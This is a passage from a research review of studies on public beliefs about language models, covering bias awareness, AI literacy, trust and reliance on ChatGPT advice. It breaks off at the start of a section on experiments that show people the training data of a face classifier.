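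People who think a language model has a mind may also look for bias in its opinions or motives. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 participants eleven scenarios, each with one manipulative reply and one neutral reply. Participants readily noticed replies that seemed biased or commercially motivated, but often missed flattery or regarded it as normal politeness. They variously held companies and developers, the model itself, or its users responsible. The neutral reply probably made the slant easier to notice than in ordinary use, where people see only one reply. Looking for a motive is also a poor way to find biases that can arise without anyone intending them, such as the one Gao and colleagues measured in hiring.

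### A program that learns from each chat

Many users believe a chatbot learns from what they type. In the 2023 interviews, ten of the 19 interviewees thought ChatGPT used their messages as training data, and eight thought it used them only to judge the quality of its replies. Two of the ten believed the resulting model was theirs alone. One had noticed the replies improving during a conversation, and the other hesitated to share her account in case someone else's messages harmed the model's training.

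Lin's article distinguishes three kinds of memory, which helps show whether chatbots learn from their users. The first is the model's weights, which stay fixed during a chat. The second is the conversation so far, which the product feeds back into the model with each new message. This can explain why replies improve as a conversation goes on. The third is notes or logs that the product may keep outside the model, parts of which it inserts into later conversations. Companies may also use old chats to train new versions, as OpenAI did by default in 2023. The belief that a chatbot learns from its users is therefore wrong if it means that the weights change during a conversation, but it can be right if it means that chats help train the next model.

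For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 Chinese users about ChatGPT's memory feature, which saves details from conversations for later use. Some thought the program remembered things only within one conversation, and might start a new chat to get rid of a mistaken instruction. Others thought their conversations became part of the training data, and feared that private information could reach strangers. A third group, often people with some technical experience, described a program that summarises conversations and stores selected points, which is the closest of the three to how the feature works. Many participants admitted they didn't know.

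These beliefs mostly affect what people are willing to tell a chatbot. In the 2023 interviews, people who thought their messages were used only to measure quality found it hard to imagine the model repeating their personal details to someone else. They could also affect what people think about bias, although neither study tested this. Someone who thinks every chat trains the model might blame other users for its biases, or expect that correcting it once will fix the problem for everyone.

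### The company behind the chatbot

People also judge a chatbot by the company they associate with it. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 21 people go through a hotel booking with Google's Gemini, which used Google's own hotel service, and with ChatGPT, which used Expedia. Participants then drew where they thought their data went. Their drawings for ChatGPT were simpler and more alike, and they trusted it more and had fewer concerns about it. This was unexpected because people usually trust a company's own services more than those of outside partners. Having a simpler picture may have reassured participants, but the brands also differed, and participants may already have had opinions about Google.

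Few users can directly observe whether a model is fair. Benk, Wettstein and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 users and then surveyed 379 people online for *Bridging the Knowledge Gap*. They found that people tend to judge fairness, safety and security by how a company handles data and how openly it shares information, including about training data. On a scale up to 100, respondents rated the importance of fairness at 77 on average, about the same as performance (76) but below privacy (87). Neither careful handling of personal data nor proper licensing of training text is evidence that the text is balanced.

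### Early research on perceptions of bias

Before 2023, few studies had asked people directly what they thought of bias in language models. Wang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *People's Perceptions Toward Bias and Related Concepts in Large Language Models*, searched two computing databases in August 2023 and found 231 records. Ten papers met their criteria, and they found five more in those papers' reference lists. The 15 studies covered systems as different as GPT-3, Siri and a word-suggestion tool for restaurant reviews.

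Only two of the 15 papers defined bias or a related term. One defined bias as systematically favouring some things over others that are equally valid. The other defined automation bias, a bias of the user rather than the model, as relying too much on a chatbot's output. The papers agreed so little on what bias means that the review could not estimate how many people recognise biased output.

The study found that participants had little understanding of how bias affects a model's output. Some complained that suggestions were too generic or that the program seemed to steer their writing, but they didn't describe these problems as bias. They may have had reason to do so, because in the restaurant study, people who saw positively slanted suggestions wrote more positive reviews than people who saw negatively slanted ones.

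Several of the review's most interesting findings come from a single survey of 77 people, many of them linguists or computer specialists. Most respondents agreed that machine-written text contains gender bias, yet half thought that such programs avoid it at least as well as people do. One respondent wrote of people who "assume ChatGPT is an objective entity". Such people trust a chatbot because they think it has no opinions, but someone who believes it has a mind, and therefore opinions, may distrust it. Ipsos and the Ada Lovelace Institute later found, in much larger samples, the same tendency to expect less discrimination from AI than from people.

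### What Danes knew in 2024

A Danish survey reported in *Exploring Trust and Literacy in Engagement With Generative AI* (Agergaard, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on how knowledge of bias relates to trust. It covered 514 adults from an online panel in August and September 2024, with quotas for gender, age, education and region that made the sample broadly representative. The trust questions were about generative AI, which for most respondents probably meant ChatGPT. Nearly half had used ChatGPT at least once, compared with 19 percent for Microsoft Copilot and 6 percent for Gemini.

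Eighteen percent of respondents agreed that they could trust generative AI, 36 percent disagreed, 39 percent chose the middle of the scale and 7 percent didn't know. Forty-three percent agreed that it welcomes users' engagement and 41 percent that its information is easy to understand, but only 14 percent called it reliable and 9 percent thought that it puts users' well-being first.

Between 69 and 81 percent of respondents correctly answered each of three general statements about AI: that some AI systems learn from interactions with users, that AI recognises patterns in its training data, and that training examples shape it. A person could get the first one right and still believe that ChatGPT learns from each message. Respondents did worse on other statements. The wrong answers and ranges in the table were calculated by subtraction from the shares that Agergaard and colleagues report.

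| Statement | Correct | Don't know | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All algorithms are a form of AI (false) | 27% | 35% | 38% |
| AI-based decisions are always free of bias (false) | 42% | 47% | 11% |
| Generative AI writes by predicting the next word (true) | 40% | at most 46% | at least 14% |
| What generative AI produces is always true (false) | 76% | 20–24% | at most 4% |

The 58 percent in the second row includes both the Danes who thought AI is unbiased, about one in nine, and those who weren't sure, nearly half. Young people were much more likely to reject the claim that AI is unbiased, while older people more often accepted it or answered "don't know".

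The questions differed too much to compare the 40 percent of Danish respondents who knew about next-word prediction with the 28 percent in the American survey. Danes judged a statement that gave the right answer, and could say they didn't know. Americans had to pick the right answer from four, including the tempting wrong one about a database.

### How knowledge and trust connect

Agergaard and colleagues then examined how 29 variables were related: eight trust items, nine knowledge items, four items on experience with particular products, three on exposure to science news, and five on age, gender, education, region and living area. They used a probabilistic graphical model, which represents each variable as a point and joins some of the points with lines called edges.

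An edge means two answers remain associated after the model accounts for all the other variables. In the earlier invented survey of sceptics and enthusiasts, people who worried about bias trusted AI less overall, but not when compared with others of the same general attitude. A graph of that survey would have edges between attitude and worry and between attitude and trust, but none between worry and trust. Attitude would be a separator, because every path between the other two runs through it.

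The software chose the graph with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which balances fit against complexity:

BIC = −2 ln *L* + *k* ln *n*.

Here *L* is the likelihood, or the probability of people's answers under the model, *k* is the number of quantities the model must estimate, and *n* is the number of respondents. With 514 respondents, ln *n* is about 6.24, so each added quantity must raise ln *L* by more than 3.12 to be worth including. An edge between two questions with five possible answers each can add 16 quantities, so it would have to raise ln *L* by about 50. An ordinary significance test would accept a far weaker association. A missing edge may therefore mean only that the relationship was too weak to include given a sample of this size.

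One of the Danish study's more surprising results is that experience with ChatGPT had no edge to any trust or knowledge item. This doesn't show that trust and use are unrelated, and the University of Melbourne and KPMG found a clear correlation between them in their much larger survey.

Trust in reliability was central in the graph, where it separated the other trust items from the false beliefs that generative AI uses only trustworthy sources and that its output is always true. People who rated generative AI as highly reliable were much more likely to believe the claim about sources, while those who rated it low tended to reject the claim or say they didn't know. The link makes sense, because few users can check every answer, and someone who thinks the program uses only good sources has less reason to check. But only about 72 of the 514 respondents agreed that generative AI is reliable,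 so the evidence about people with high trust comes from a small group.

The knowledge items on next-word prediction and the use of earlier messages were linked to the other trust items by a different route, through the feeling that generative AI welcomes engagement. People who felt welcome were more likely to know that it takes earlier messages into account. They may have learned this by having longer conversations, although the graph showed no link with experience of any product.

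Awareness of bias connected general knowledge of AI to the items about generative AI, and through them to trust. Agergaard and colleagues call the bias item the bridge in their results section, but in their discussion they call the belief about sources the bridge. Both descriptions fit a single path from general AI knowledge to awareness of bias, then to the belief about sources, then to trust in reliability, and finally to the other trust items. If that is the path, knowing whether someone thinks AI can be biased does not help predict their overall trust once we know how reliable they think AI is.

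The graph has no arrows, and at least three explanations would produce the same edges. People may believe that the sources are good, conclude that the program is reliable, and so trust it in general. Or they may trust the technology in general, assume that it is reliable, and infer that its sources must be good. Or good experiences may convince them that the program is reliable, which leads them both to trust it in general and to infer that its sources are good. In all three cases, the belief about sources and overall trust would be correlated in the whole sample but not among people who give the same reliability rating.

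These explanations have different implications for teaching. If the first is right, telling people about poor sources in the training data should lower their trust. If the second or third is right, it might correct the belief without changing their trust. Agergaard and colleagues write that trust "mediates" between kinds of knowledge, which can sound like a causal claim, but they surveyed each person only once. Like the opinion polls, their survey cannot show whether trust or knowledge came first, or rule out a shared cause.

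The "don't know" answers raise another difficulty. At most 4 percent of respondents thought that output is always true, so the edge between this item and trust in reliability must come mostly from the difference between people who rejected the claim and people who were unsure. Women chose "don't know" more often than men, and Agergaard and colleagues warn that this may explain much of the link they found between gender and knowledge. "Don't know" answers could also explain much of the other edges in the graph. Between 16 and 27 percent of respondents gave that answer to the specific trust items, and people who are reluctant to commit themselves on one question may well be reluctant on others.

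### Why simplified accounts also mislead

Lin argues that slogans meant to correct these pictures, such as "it only repeats its data" or "it is just autocomplete", are also misleading, because they reduce language models to one thing that is true of them.

Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word, especially famous or standard ones, but most of what they write recombines patterns from many sources. Someone who thinks that a model only repeats its data may worry about plagiarism and overlook invented facts. That view also fails to explain useful new results. Lin mentions AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model proposes solutions and a program tests them. It matched the best known solution on most of 67 mathematical problems and improved on it in several.

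The same slogan correctly points to training data as a source of bias, but it wrongly implies that a model copies the bias in its data exactly. For example, the models that Liu and colleagues trained gave more lopsided answers than their training examples.

The phrase "just autocomplete" describes the first stage of training well, but is a poor guide to what a finished product can do. In an early example that Lin cites, a model with access to genetics databases scored 0.83 on a genetics test, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. Both results are compatible with next-token prediction. "The average of the internet" has a similar weakness, because bland answers often result from the prompt and the product's settings.

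Another popular belief is that a chatbot is a neutral model behind a removable filter. People who believe this may think they can get unbiased answers by tricking the chatbot into dropping its polite manner, but there is no neutral model underneath.

Professional bodies also use simplified accounts. Lin points to the AI policies of scientific publishers, including a warning from the Association for Psychological Science that language models can produce content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". The warning is fair, but whether it applies depends on the model's sources and tools and whether anyone checked the result.

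Dismissive accounts of language models could lead people to reject good answers, just as thinking of a model as a database could lead them to accept bad ones. Lin describes a 2024 trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher on diagnosis than doctors with conventional resources, while doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. In a later trial, doctors and the model first assessed each case separately, and the model then combined the two assessments. The doctors scored 82 to 85 percent, compared with 75 percent with conventional resources. Lin attributes the improvement to the change in working method. Neither result shows that the doctors in the first trial misunderstood the model.

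Lin's article makes a conceptual argument and does not test whether people who repeat these slogans rely on language models less appropriately. Knowledge tests do not measure this either. The American and Danish surveys both count next-word prediction as the correct answer, but people who give that answer may reject every reply as guesswork or accept whatever sounds fluent.

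## Studies relating AI knowledge to trust and use

People who score higher on tests of AI knowledge are often less inclined to use AI, whereas people who rate their own knowledge highly tend to trust it and use it more. Both can be true because test scores and self-ratings are only weakly related. Most of the evidence comes from surveys that measure each person only once, so it can't show that learning about AI changes how people use it.

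Researchers call knowledge of AI "AI literacy". Objective AI literacy is a score on a test with right and wrong answers, while self-rated AI literacy is how much people say they know or how well they say they can use AI. Several studies also measure receptivity, a person's inclination to use AI or have it do a task. Receptivity differs from trust and reliance. Someone may want AI to write a funny story without trusting it, and wanting the story doesn't show whether they would accept a wrong answer.

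### Lower test scores and greater receptivity

Across seven studies, *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025) mostly found that people who knew less about AI wanted to use it more. When Tully, Longoni and Appel asked 432 people in four groups to predict the relationship, between 64 and 74 percent of each group said that people who know more about AI would want to use it more. All 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who know more about AI.

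In six of the seven studies, participants took one of two multiple-choice tests. Tully and colleagues wrote one, a 25-question test, from public teaching materials, with advice from data scientists and programmers. Claude and ChatGPT wrote the questions for the other, on 17 skills listed in an earlier framework. The questions range from the purpose of training data to where a web service stores files "in the cloud". Neither test has a question about how a language model produces an answer, so someone could score high and still think that ChatGPT looks its answers up in a database.

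In Study 2, the one most directly about a language model, 234 American undergraduates took the 25-question test, read a report written by ChatGPT, and rated how they would use such a program for four writing assignments, including an opinion piece on vegetarianism and a poem about falling in love in Venice. The scale ran from 1 (not using it) to 5 (submitting its text unchanged). Of the students, 42 percent failed an attention check, but the result stayed significant when they were excluded.

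The later studies asked about AI more broadly. In Study 4, 1,006 people representative of the US population took the same test and said whether they would prefer a human or an "AI algorithm" to do five tasks, such as creating a recipe or training new employees. In Study 5, 1,000 online participants took the 17-question test and rated four statements about AI products. One statement was about having as much trust in companies that use AI as in other companies, so this measure of receptivity partly reflects trust.

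In Study 7, 1,006 members of a consumer panel took the 17-question test and were randomly assigned to one of two lists of ten tasks. Both lists covered the same fields, but one contained tasks that seem to need distinctly human traits, such as writing an opinionated editorial or counselling dying patients. The other contained tasks that do not, such as checking a news outlet's sources or analysing medical test results.

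Each coefficient in the table is the average difference in receptivity between people whose test scores differ by one correct answer. The last column shows each coefficient multiplied by the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of their spread, which makes the two tests easier to compare.

| Study and measure of receptivity | Per extra correct answer | Per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
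| Study 2: using a chatbot for assignments (1 to 5) | −0.05 | −0.2 |
| Study 4: preferring AI to a human for five tasks (1 to 7) | −0.10 | −0.5 |
| Study 5: agreeing with statements about AI products (1 to 7) | −0.04 | −0.1 |
| Study 7: preferring AI for tasks that need human traits (1 to 7) | −0.12 | −0.4 |
| Study 7: preferring AI for tasks that do not (1 to 7) | +0.08 | +0.2 |

All of these coefficients are statistically significant, but the links are modest. The published statistics imply that test scores account for about 10 percent of the variation in receptivity in Study 4, about 5 percent in Study 2 and about 0.5 percent in Study 5. Many people don't fit the pattern, including well-informed people who are keen on AI and poorly informed people who are not.

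The two remaining studies without data on actual use had results in the same direction. In Study 6, 1,099 people chose between AI and a human for 26 tasks, and those with lower scores leaned more towards AI. Study 1 compared 27 countries and found less enthusiasm for AI where there was more AI "talent", an index based on measures such as job titles, programming activity and coursework. In countries with twice the talent score, agreement with positive statements about AI was on average about 6 percentage points lower, or just under 4 points lower after adjusting for human development. Study 1 is weaker evidence about individuals, because a country may have many AI engineers and a public that knows little about AI.

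### The idea that AI seems magical

Tully and colleagues propose that people who know less about AI find it more magical. When a program writes a joke, someone who doesn't know how the program works may think it has a sense of humour and feel awe. Someone who knows about pattern matching can explain the joke without assuming the program has a sense of humour, and so may feel less awe.

As a test of this, participants in Study 4 rated how far they agreed with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". People with lower scores agreed more, and people who agreed more were more receptive to AI. A mediation analysis estimates how much of the link between two things runs through a third. Here, the part running through perceived magic was between 0.01 and 0.03 per correct answer, out of a total of 0.10. Even if the theory is right, this measure of magic accounts for less than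 a third of the link in Study 4. In Study 5, which added questions about awe, there was a similar indirect path from lower scores to perceived magic, then to awe, then to receptivity.

Study 7 also supports the theory. If low scorers prefer AI because its human-like feats amaze them, their preference should disappear for tasks that involve no such feats. In fact, people who knew more were more receptive to AI for tasks such as scaling up a recipe or calculating how much fabric a clothing line needs. Participants did not choose their list of tasks, so this reversal must come from the tasks rather than from differences between the people given each list. But the lists may differ in more than how magical AI seems when it does the work. A correct answer is also easier to define for a fabric calculation than for an editorial, and knowledgeable people may care about that.

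A more direct test, reported in the appendix, gave weaker results. Tully and colleagues told 1,032 people about AI-written songs, describing the technology to some as enchanting and magical and to others as practical and efficient. They then asked how likely participants were to use AI to write a song for a friend's birthday. If seeing AI as magical drives the link, the link should be stronger after the magical description. It was slightly stronger, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .38).

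### Whether worry about bias explains the link

Other results from the same research count against the explanation that well-informed people hold back from AI because they know it can be biased or harmful. In Study 5, people with higher scores thought AI was more capable and feared its effects on humanity less. In a follow-up with 202 people, those with higher scores also considered it more ethical to have AI do the 26 tasks from Study 6, which included hiring and firing employees. Another follow-up, with 203 people, found no reliable link between knowledge and perceived capability, so the evidence on capability is mixed.

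These attitudes should have made knowledgeable people more receptive. When Tully and colleagues accounted for fear and perceived capability in Study 5, the negative link between knowledge and receptivity grew stronger. Among people who feared AI equally and thought it equally capable, those who knew more were even less inclined to use it than in the comparison that ignored these attitudes.

However, none of the studies measured how much people worried about bias. The questions about fear were about things like AI turning against humans or making them obsolete. For the ethics question, people gave an overall judgment of each task, and someone could think it ethical to use AI for hiring while still expecting some unfair decisions. The results therefore make worry about bias an unlikely explanation but don't rule it out.

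The 25-question test includes one question on bias. It asks whether an algorithm's results can be biased against specific groups, and the correct answer is that they can be, "even with correct data and training". Someone who answers that bias occurs only when the data are incomplete gets no credit, although that person may be very worried about biased data. Tully and colleagues did not report results for this question alone, but they analysed the seven questions on limitations and ethics, including this one, separately from the 18 technical questions. Higher scores on either set went with lower receptivity, so the association does not seem to be specific to knowledge of AI's limits.

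### A reanalysis of reported use

Study 3 is the only one of the seven that asked people about their past use of AI. It asked 401 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, how often in the previous six months they had used five kinds of AI tool: image generators, productivity tools, website design services, health apps, and writing assistants such as ChatGPT. Answers ranged from 1 (never) to 5 (weekly). For each additional correct answer on the 17-question test, average frequency of use was 0.09 points lower. The link remained after adjustment for general knowledge, gender, desire for autonomy and readiness to adopt technology.

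Averaging the five tools hides a large difference in how many people had used them. About two-thirds of participants had used a writing assistant, but for each of the other four tools, 65 to 78 percent had never used it. In *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, Inouzhe Valdes (2026) used the published data to analyse text tools separately. He reproduced the overall link, but found that it came mainly from the other four kinds of tool.

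The main analysis used an ordered logit model, which treats the five answers as ranked without assuming equal steps between them. The table gives the coefficient for a one-standard-deviation increase in test score. A negative coefficient means that people with higher scores are less likely to report more frequent use. The p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong by chance if there were none.

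| Tools | Adjusted for age, income, general knowledge, autonomy and gender (401 people) | Adjusted for technology readiness, general knowledge, autonomy and gender (379 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | −0.090 (p = .387) | −0.290 (p = .010) |
| Image, productivity, website and health | −0.377 (p < .001) | −0.502 (p < .001) |

Raising *e* to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio. With the first set of adjustments, one standard deviation more knowledge multiplies the odds of more frequent use by 0.91 for text tools and 0.69 for the others. The model also predicts that the share of people who never use text tools rises from 27 percent among those two standard deviations below the average knowledge score to 35 percent among those two above it. For the other tools, the share rises from 50 to 82 percent.

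The result for text tools depends on the adjustments, and technology readiness probably explains some of the change. People with higher test scores were readier to adopt new technology, and people who were readier to adopt it used AI more, which can partly hide a negative link between knowledge and use. The first column is therefore the closer test of whether people who know more use ChatGPT less, and it shows no clear difference. The second column compares people who are equally keen on technology, and among them, those who know more use ChatGPT less. The columns also differ in other adjustments and by 22 participants, so technology readiness may not explain the whole change in the result.

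The coefficient of −0.090 for text tools has a standard error that implies a plausible range from about −0.29 to 0.11, so there could still be a fair-sized negative link between knowledge and use. With the second set of adjustments, the range for text tools runs from about −0.51 to −0.07 and just includes the estimate for the other tools. Inouzhe Valdes avoids calling the text result a true zero. He chose to split the tools after the data were public, and his criticism applies to Study 3 rather than to the other six studies. Tully and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

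Careless answering could also produce part of the pattern. Someone who clicks at random will do badly on the test and average about 3 on a five-point scale. Honest answers about image generators would be much lower, because most people had never used them, so careless participants would seem both poorly informed and enthusiastic. The distortion would be smaller for writing assistants, because honest answers about them covered the whole scale. Study 3 began with an attention check that removed four people, but it may not have caught everyone who lost interest later.

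For language models, this supports a narrower claim than the original article's title. Study 2 found that students who knew less about AI were more willing to use a chatbot for their assignments, but it measured intentions, and the highest point on its scale described handing in a chatbot's work as one's own. Study 3 measured reported use, but the link between lower knowledge and use of text tools is weak and unstable. Both studies were also done when language models were newer to most people. If amazement did attract people who knew little, it may attract fewer of them now that about half of American adults use chatbots.

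### Studies in which literacy goes with more trust

Many other studies report that people with higher AI literacy trust and use AI more. Hu (2026), in *Psychological predictors of continued ChatGPT use among university students*, surveyed 450 students in mainland China who already used ChatGPT, which they could reach only through a virtual private network or a relay service. Students one standard deviation higher in AI literacy were half a standard deviation higher in trust (standardised coefficient 0.50). Higher AI literacy was also associated with more continued use, partly because students with higher AI literacy trusted ChatGPT more and felt more confident in their academic ability.

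The link between AI literacy and trust was weaker among students with high anxiety about AI (a coefficient of 0.25) than among those with low anxiety (0.76). Anxious students who claimed to know a lot about AI trusted it only a little more than anxious students who claimed to know less. The anxiety questions asked about discomfort with using AI, so they didn't measure worry about bias specifically.

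Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of college students’ AI literacy on perceived usefulness*, found an even closer relationship among 563 Chinese undergraduates. Literacy correlated at about 0.60 with trust and 0.64 with how useful students thought AI was. The figures were almost the same for science and humanities students. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which people who knew more about AI were more likely to intend to use it, and those who knew little had mostly negative attitudes.

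Hu measured literacy by asking people to rate themselves, as did Li and colleagues. One of the statements Hu gave students was "I can assess the trustworthiness of the information ChatGPT provides". Hu calls literacy an "objective competence", but agreeing with this statement shows only that a student feels able to judge the answers. A student who feels able to spot errors has a reason to trust the tool, whether or not the feeling is justified.

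### Tested and self-rated knowledge

People's ratings of their own AI knowledge may be a poor substitute for tests. In autumn 2025, Das, Thompson and Bego (2026, *Incoming Engineering Students’ GenAI Literacy*) asked 212 new engineering students at the University of Louisville to rate their own knowledge and take an 11-question test, which included a question on fairness when AI screens job applications. The correlation between self-ratings and test scores was only 0.07, which was not statistically significant.

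Students with more experience of generative AI rated themselves higher (68 versus 60 on a scale of 0 to 100) but answered slightly fewer questions correctly (55 versus 60 percent, or about half a question on the whole test). This fits the earlier American survey, in which regular chatbot users were no better than others at explaining how a chatbot answers. Das and colleagues conclude that frequent use may increase confidence without improving understanding, though their survey cannot show which came first.

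A short test measures knowledge imprecisely, which weakens its correlation with other measures. Reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, reflects how consistently a measure's questions measure the same thing. It was 0.53 for this test and 0.77 for the self-ratings. The usual correction divides the observed correlation, 0.07, by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which gives 0.11. This is still weak, so the test's imprecision doesn't explain why test scores and self-ratings are nearly unrelated.

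A longer test gave similar results. For *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave 288 working and trainee teachers in Taiwan questions set in realistic classroom situations and asked them to rate themselves on matching topics. Correlations between test scores and self-ratings ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. Statistical grouping identified 43 teachers who rated themselves highly but had lower scores, and 59 who rated themselves poorly but had scores near the average. Because some teachers overrate themselves and others underrate themselves, researchers can't correct self-ratings by subtracting a fixed amount. When the researchers grouped teachers with and without earlier training separately, they found a mildly overconfident group only among those with training.

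With correlations this low, self-rated knowledge can go with more trust while tested knowledge goes with less, even among the same people. Let *a* be the correlation between self-rated and tested knowledge, and *b* the correlation between self-rated knowledge and trust. The correlation between tested knowledge and trust must then lie within

*ab* ± √[(1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)].

If *a* is 0.15 and *b* is 0.5, the correlation between knowledge and trust could be anywhere from −0.78 to 0.93. We can therefore infer almost nothing about whether knowledgeable people trust AI from the fact that confident people do.

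Study 3 of Tully and colleagues gives an example of this. In a single analysis of 379 people, those who reported being more ready to adopt technology tended to use AI more, while those with higher test scores tended to use it less. Readiness to adopt technology is self-reported, but it isn't the same as self-rated AI literacy.

Some of the link between self-rated literacy and trust may also come from the questionnaires. People who tend to agree with any statement will agree both that they understand AI and that they trust it. Self-ratings of literacy also often include skill in using AI, with statements such as "I am skilled in using AI applications to help me complete daily tasks". Someone who distrusts AI and avoids it will probably disagree. Such statements partly measure use of AI, which accounts for some of their correlation with it.

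However, studies that use self-ratings do not always find more trust, and studies that use tests do not always find less favourable attitudes. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people with higher self-rated literacy relied more on a conversational assistant but trusted its competence less. In Study 5, people with higher test scores thought AI more capable. In the Danish survey, which also used test questions, the link with trust depended on the particular belief, and trust was higher among people who wrongly thought that generative AI uses only trustworthy sources.

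The studies also differ in their participants and questions. Hu surveyed Chinese students who had gone to some trouble to use ChatGPT, and asked whether they would rely on it for academic work. Most of Tully and colleagues' participants were Americans choosing between a human and an unspecified algorithm, often for creative or personal tasks. A person could trust ChatGPT to explain a statistical test and still prefer a human to plan a wedding. Neither Das and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues measured trust. A fairer comparison would test the same people's knowledge, have them rate it themselves, ask them the same questions about trust, and then observe how they used a language model's answers.

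Even a good test would not show the direction of causation. Randomly assigning people to lessons avoids this problem, and in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, short lessons lowered trust in ChatGPT for health questions.

Knowledge of AI may matter more for how people use language models than for how much they use them. Hossain (2026) surveyed 382 students at an American university for *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*. AI literacy predicted what type of user a student was, while beliefs about the value and difficulty of using AI predicted how heavily the student relied on it. About a third were "strategic" users, who used AI deliberately and evaluated what it wrote, and 4.5 percent were "dependent" users.

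Strategic users scored lowest on the study's measures of success because these measured what students had achieved with AI, and strategic users had done much of their work without it. Hossain argues that such measures give higher scores to students who depend on AI. Any survey that treats frequent use as a sign of reliance has the same problem, because a student who checks every answer and one who copies every answer may both report using ChatGPT daily.

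### What students did with ChatGPT's advice

Records of conversations can show what self-reports leave out. In *Do Students Rely on AI?*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) analysed 315 conversations between 182 university students and GPT-4, each about one quiz question in mathematics, physics, chemistry, economics or public health. The students normally learned in groups led by other students, but for 30 minutes in three weeks of autumn 2023, ChatGPT replaced their human study partners.

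The researchers labelled each conversation for whether ChatGPT was correct, whether it addressed the student's question, whether the student followed its advice, and whether the final answer was right. Teaching assistants graded the final answers, and another model, GPT-4o, supplied the other labels. The table combines the published categories.

| ChatGPT's advice | Conversations | Student followed it | Of these, final answer right | Student did not follow it | Of these, final answer right |
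|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and relevant | 212 | 131 (62%) | 65 | 81 (38%) | 35 |
| Correct but irrelevant | 47 | 2 (4%) | 1 | 45 (96%) | 6 |
| Wrong | 56 | 30 (54%) | 17 | 26 (46%) | 9 |

Students ignored correct and relevant advice in 81 of 212 conversations. In 35 of these they got the answer right anyway, perhaps because they already knew how to solve the problem. The other 46 are the clearest cases of under-reliance. Students followed wrong advice and gave a wrong answer in only 13 conversations.

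Zheng and colleagues conclude from these counts that students did not over-rely on ChatGPT and thought critically about the problems. But ChatGPT gave far more correct advice than wrong advice, so students had many more chances to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice. They made the two errors at similar rates, ignoring 22 percent of the correct advice (46 of 212) and following 23 percent of the wrong advice (13 of 56).

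The students also showed little ability to tell good advice from bad. They followed 62 percent of the correct and relevant advice and 54 percent of the wrong advice. With only 56 cases of wrong advice, that 8-point gap could easily be due to chance. The user in the earlier invented example was about as bad at telling right answers from wrong ones, but rejected far fewer answers.

Some of the labels are doubtful, though. Students who followed advice labelled wrong were right 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for those who followed advice labelled correct. Either some of the wrong advice was partly useful or GPT-4o mislabelled some conversations. Its labels matched human ones in over 85 percent of the cases checked, which leaves room for errors that could matter in a group of 56.

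It is also hard to say what counts as following advice. One student asked for the formula relating heat to entropy, got the correct one, and then divided by 20 instead of 293, apparently using degrees Celsius where the formula needs kelvins. Zheng and colleagues classify this as correct advice that the student followed but applied badly, yet when they explain the example, they say that the student did not follow it. Altogether, students followed correct and relevant advice and still got the wrong answer in 66 conversations. A quiz that asks people only to accept or reject an answer would not show whether they can use a correct formula.

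Survey answers about use measure what students did less directly than these records do. In Hu's survey, students' intention to keep using ChatGPT correlated at 0.98 with their reported current use, once the analysis allowed for measurement error. Students evidently answered both sets of questions in much the same way, and their answers may reflect a general attitude to ChatGPT as much as what they had done. A survey of the students in the quiz sessions could have recorded all 182 as users, including those who ignored correct advice, and would have missed how briefly many of them used ChatGPT. Of the 182, 87 consulted it on only one question, although they saw about three on average, and 58 of those 87 got that question wrong.

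Zheng and colleagues did not test what students knew about AI, so it is impossible to tell from the records whether better-informed students were better at choosing which advice to follow. The students were also new to ChatGPT and used to human help. Das and colleagues cite later surveys in which 92 percent of British undergraduates and 85 percent of American ones used AI for their coursework. Students today may well ignore less of a model's advice, but these surveys did not measure whether they have become better at recognising when it is wrong.

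## Experiments that show people the training data

People trust an AI system more when they see signs that its training data are good, but most don't notice when race and emotion are correlated in the data. The main evidence comes from online experiments by Cheng Chen, S. Shyam Sundar and their colleagues at Pennsylvania State University, Elon University and Oregon State University. Because the researchers randomly assigned what each participant saw, they could show that information about training data changes trust, which the surveys could not. But the participants judged a program that classifies faces as happy or sad, and only some of the results apply to language models.

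### Accurate and inaccurate labels

A face classifier learns from photographs that people have labelled with the right answer, such as "joy" or "sadness". Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, introduced 430 people to a website called Emotion Reader AI in July 2022. They told participants that the system had learned from nearly 10,000 facial images labelled by volunteers. The website did not actually use AI, and the researchers explained this at the end.

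Participants saw a small sample of the labelled faces. The labels were all correct for 219 participants. For the other 211, half of the happy faces were labelled "sad" and half of the sad faces were labelled "happy". Everyone then rated how credible the training data were. Next, 140 participants saw the system classify two White and two Black faces correctly, 144 saw it classify both White faces correctly and both Black faces incorrectly, and 146 saw no results.

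Chen and Sundar then used a questionnaire to measure three kinds of trust on 7-point scales. Cognitive trust is the belief that the system is competent and reliable, affective trust is an emotional bond with it, and behavioural trust is willingness to act on its judgments. The behavioural trust score therefore reflects how willing participants said they were to act on the system's judgments, not whether they did.

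Correct labels raised the perceived credibility of the data by 3.15 points, a very large effect for this scale. Each extra point of credibility was associated with 0.21 more points of cognitive trust, so correct labels had an estimated effect on cognitive trust, through credibility, of 3.15 × 0.21, or 0.66 points. The same calculation gave 1.46 points for affective trust and 1.97 for behavioural trust. These estimates depend partly on a correlation between credibility and trust, because only the labels were randomly assigned.

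The effect on cognitive trust depended heavily on what participants saw the system do. The table shows estimated cognitive trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, for people who found the data more credible and those who found it less credible.

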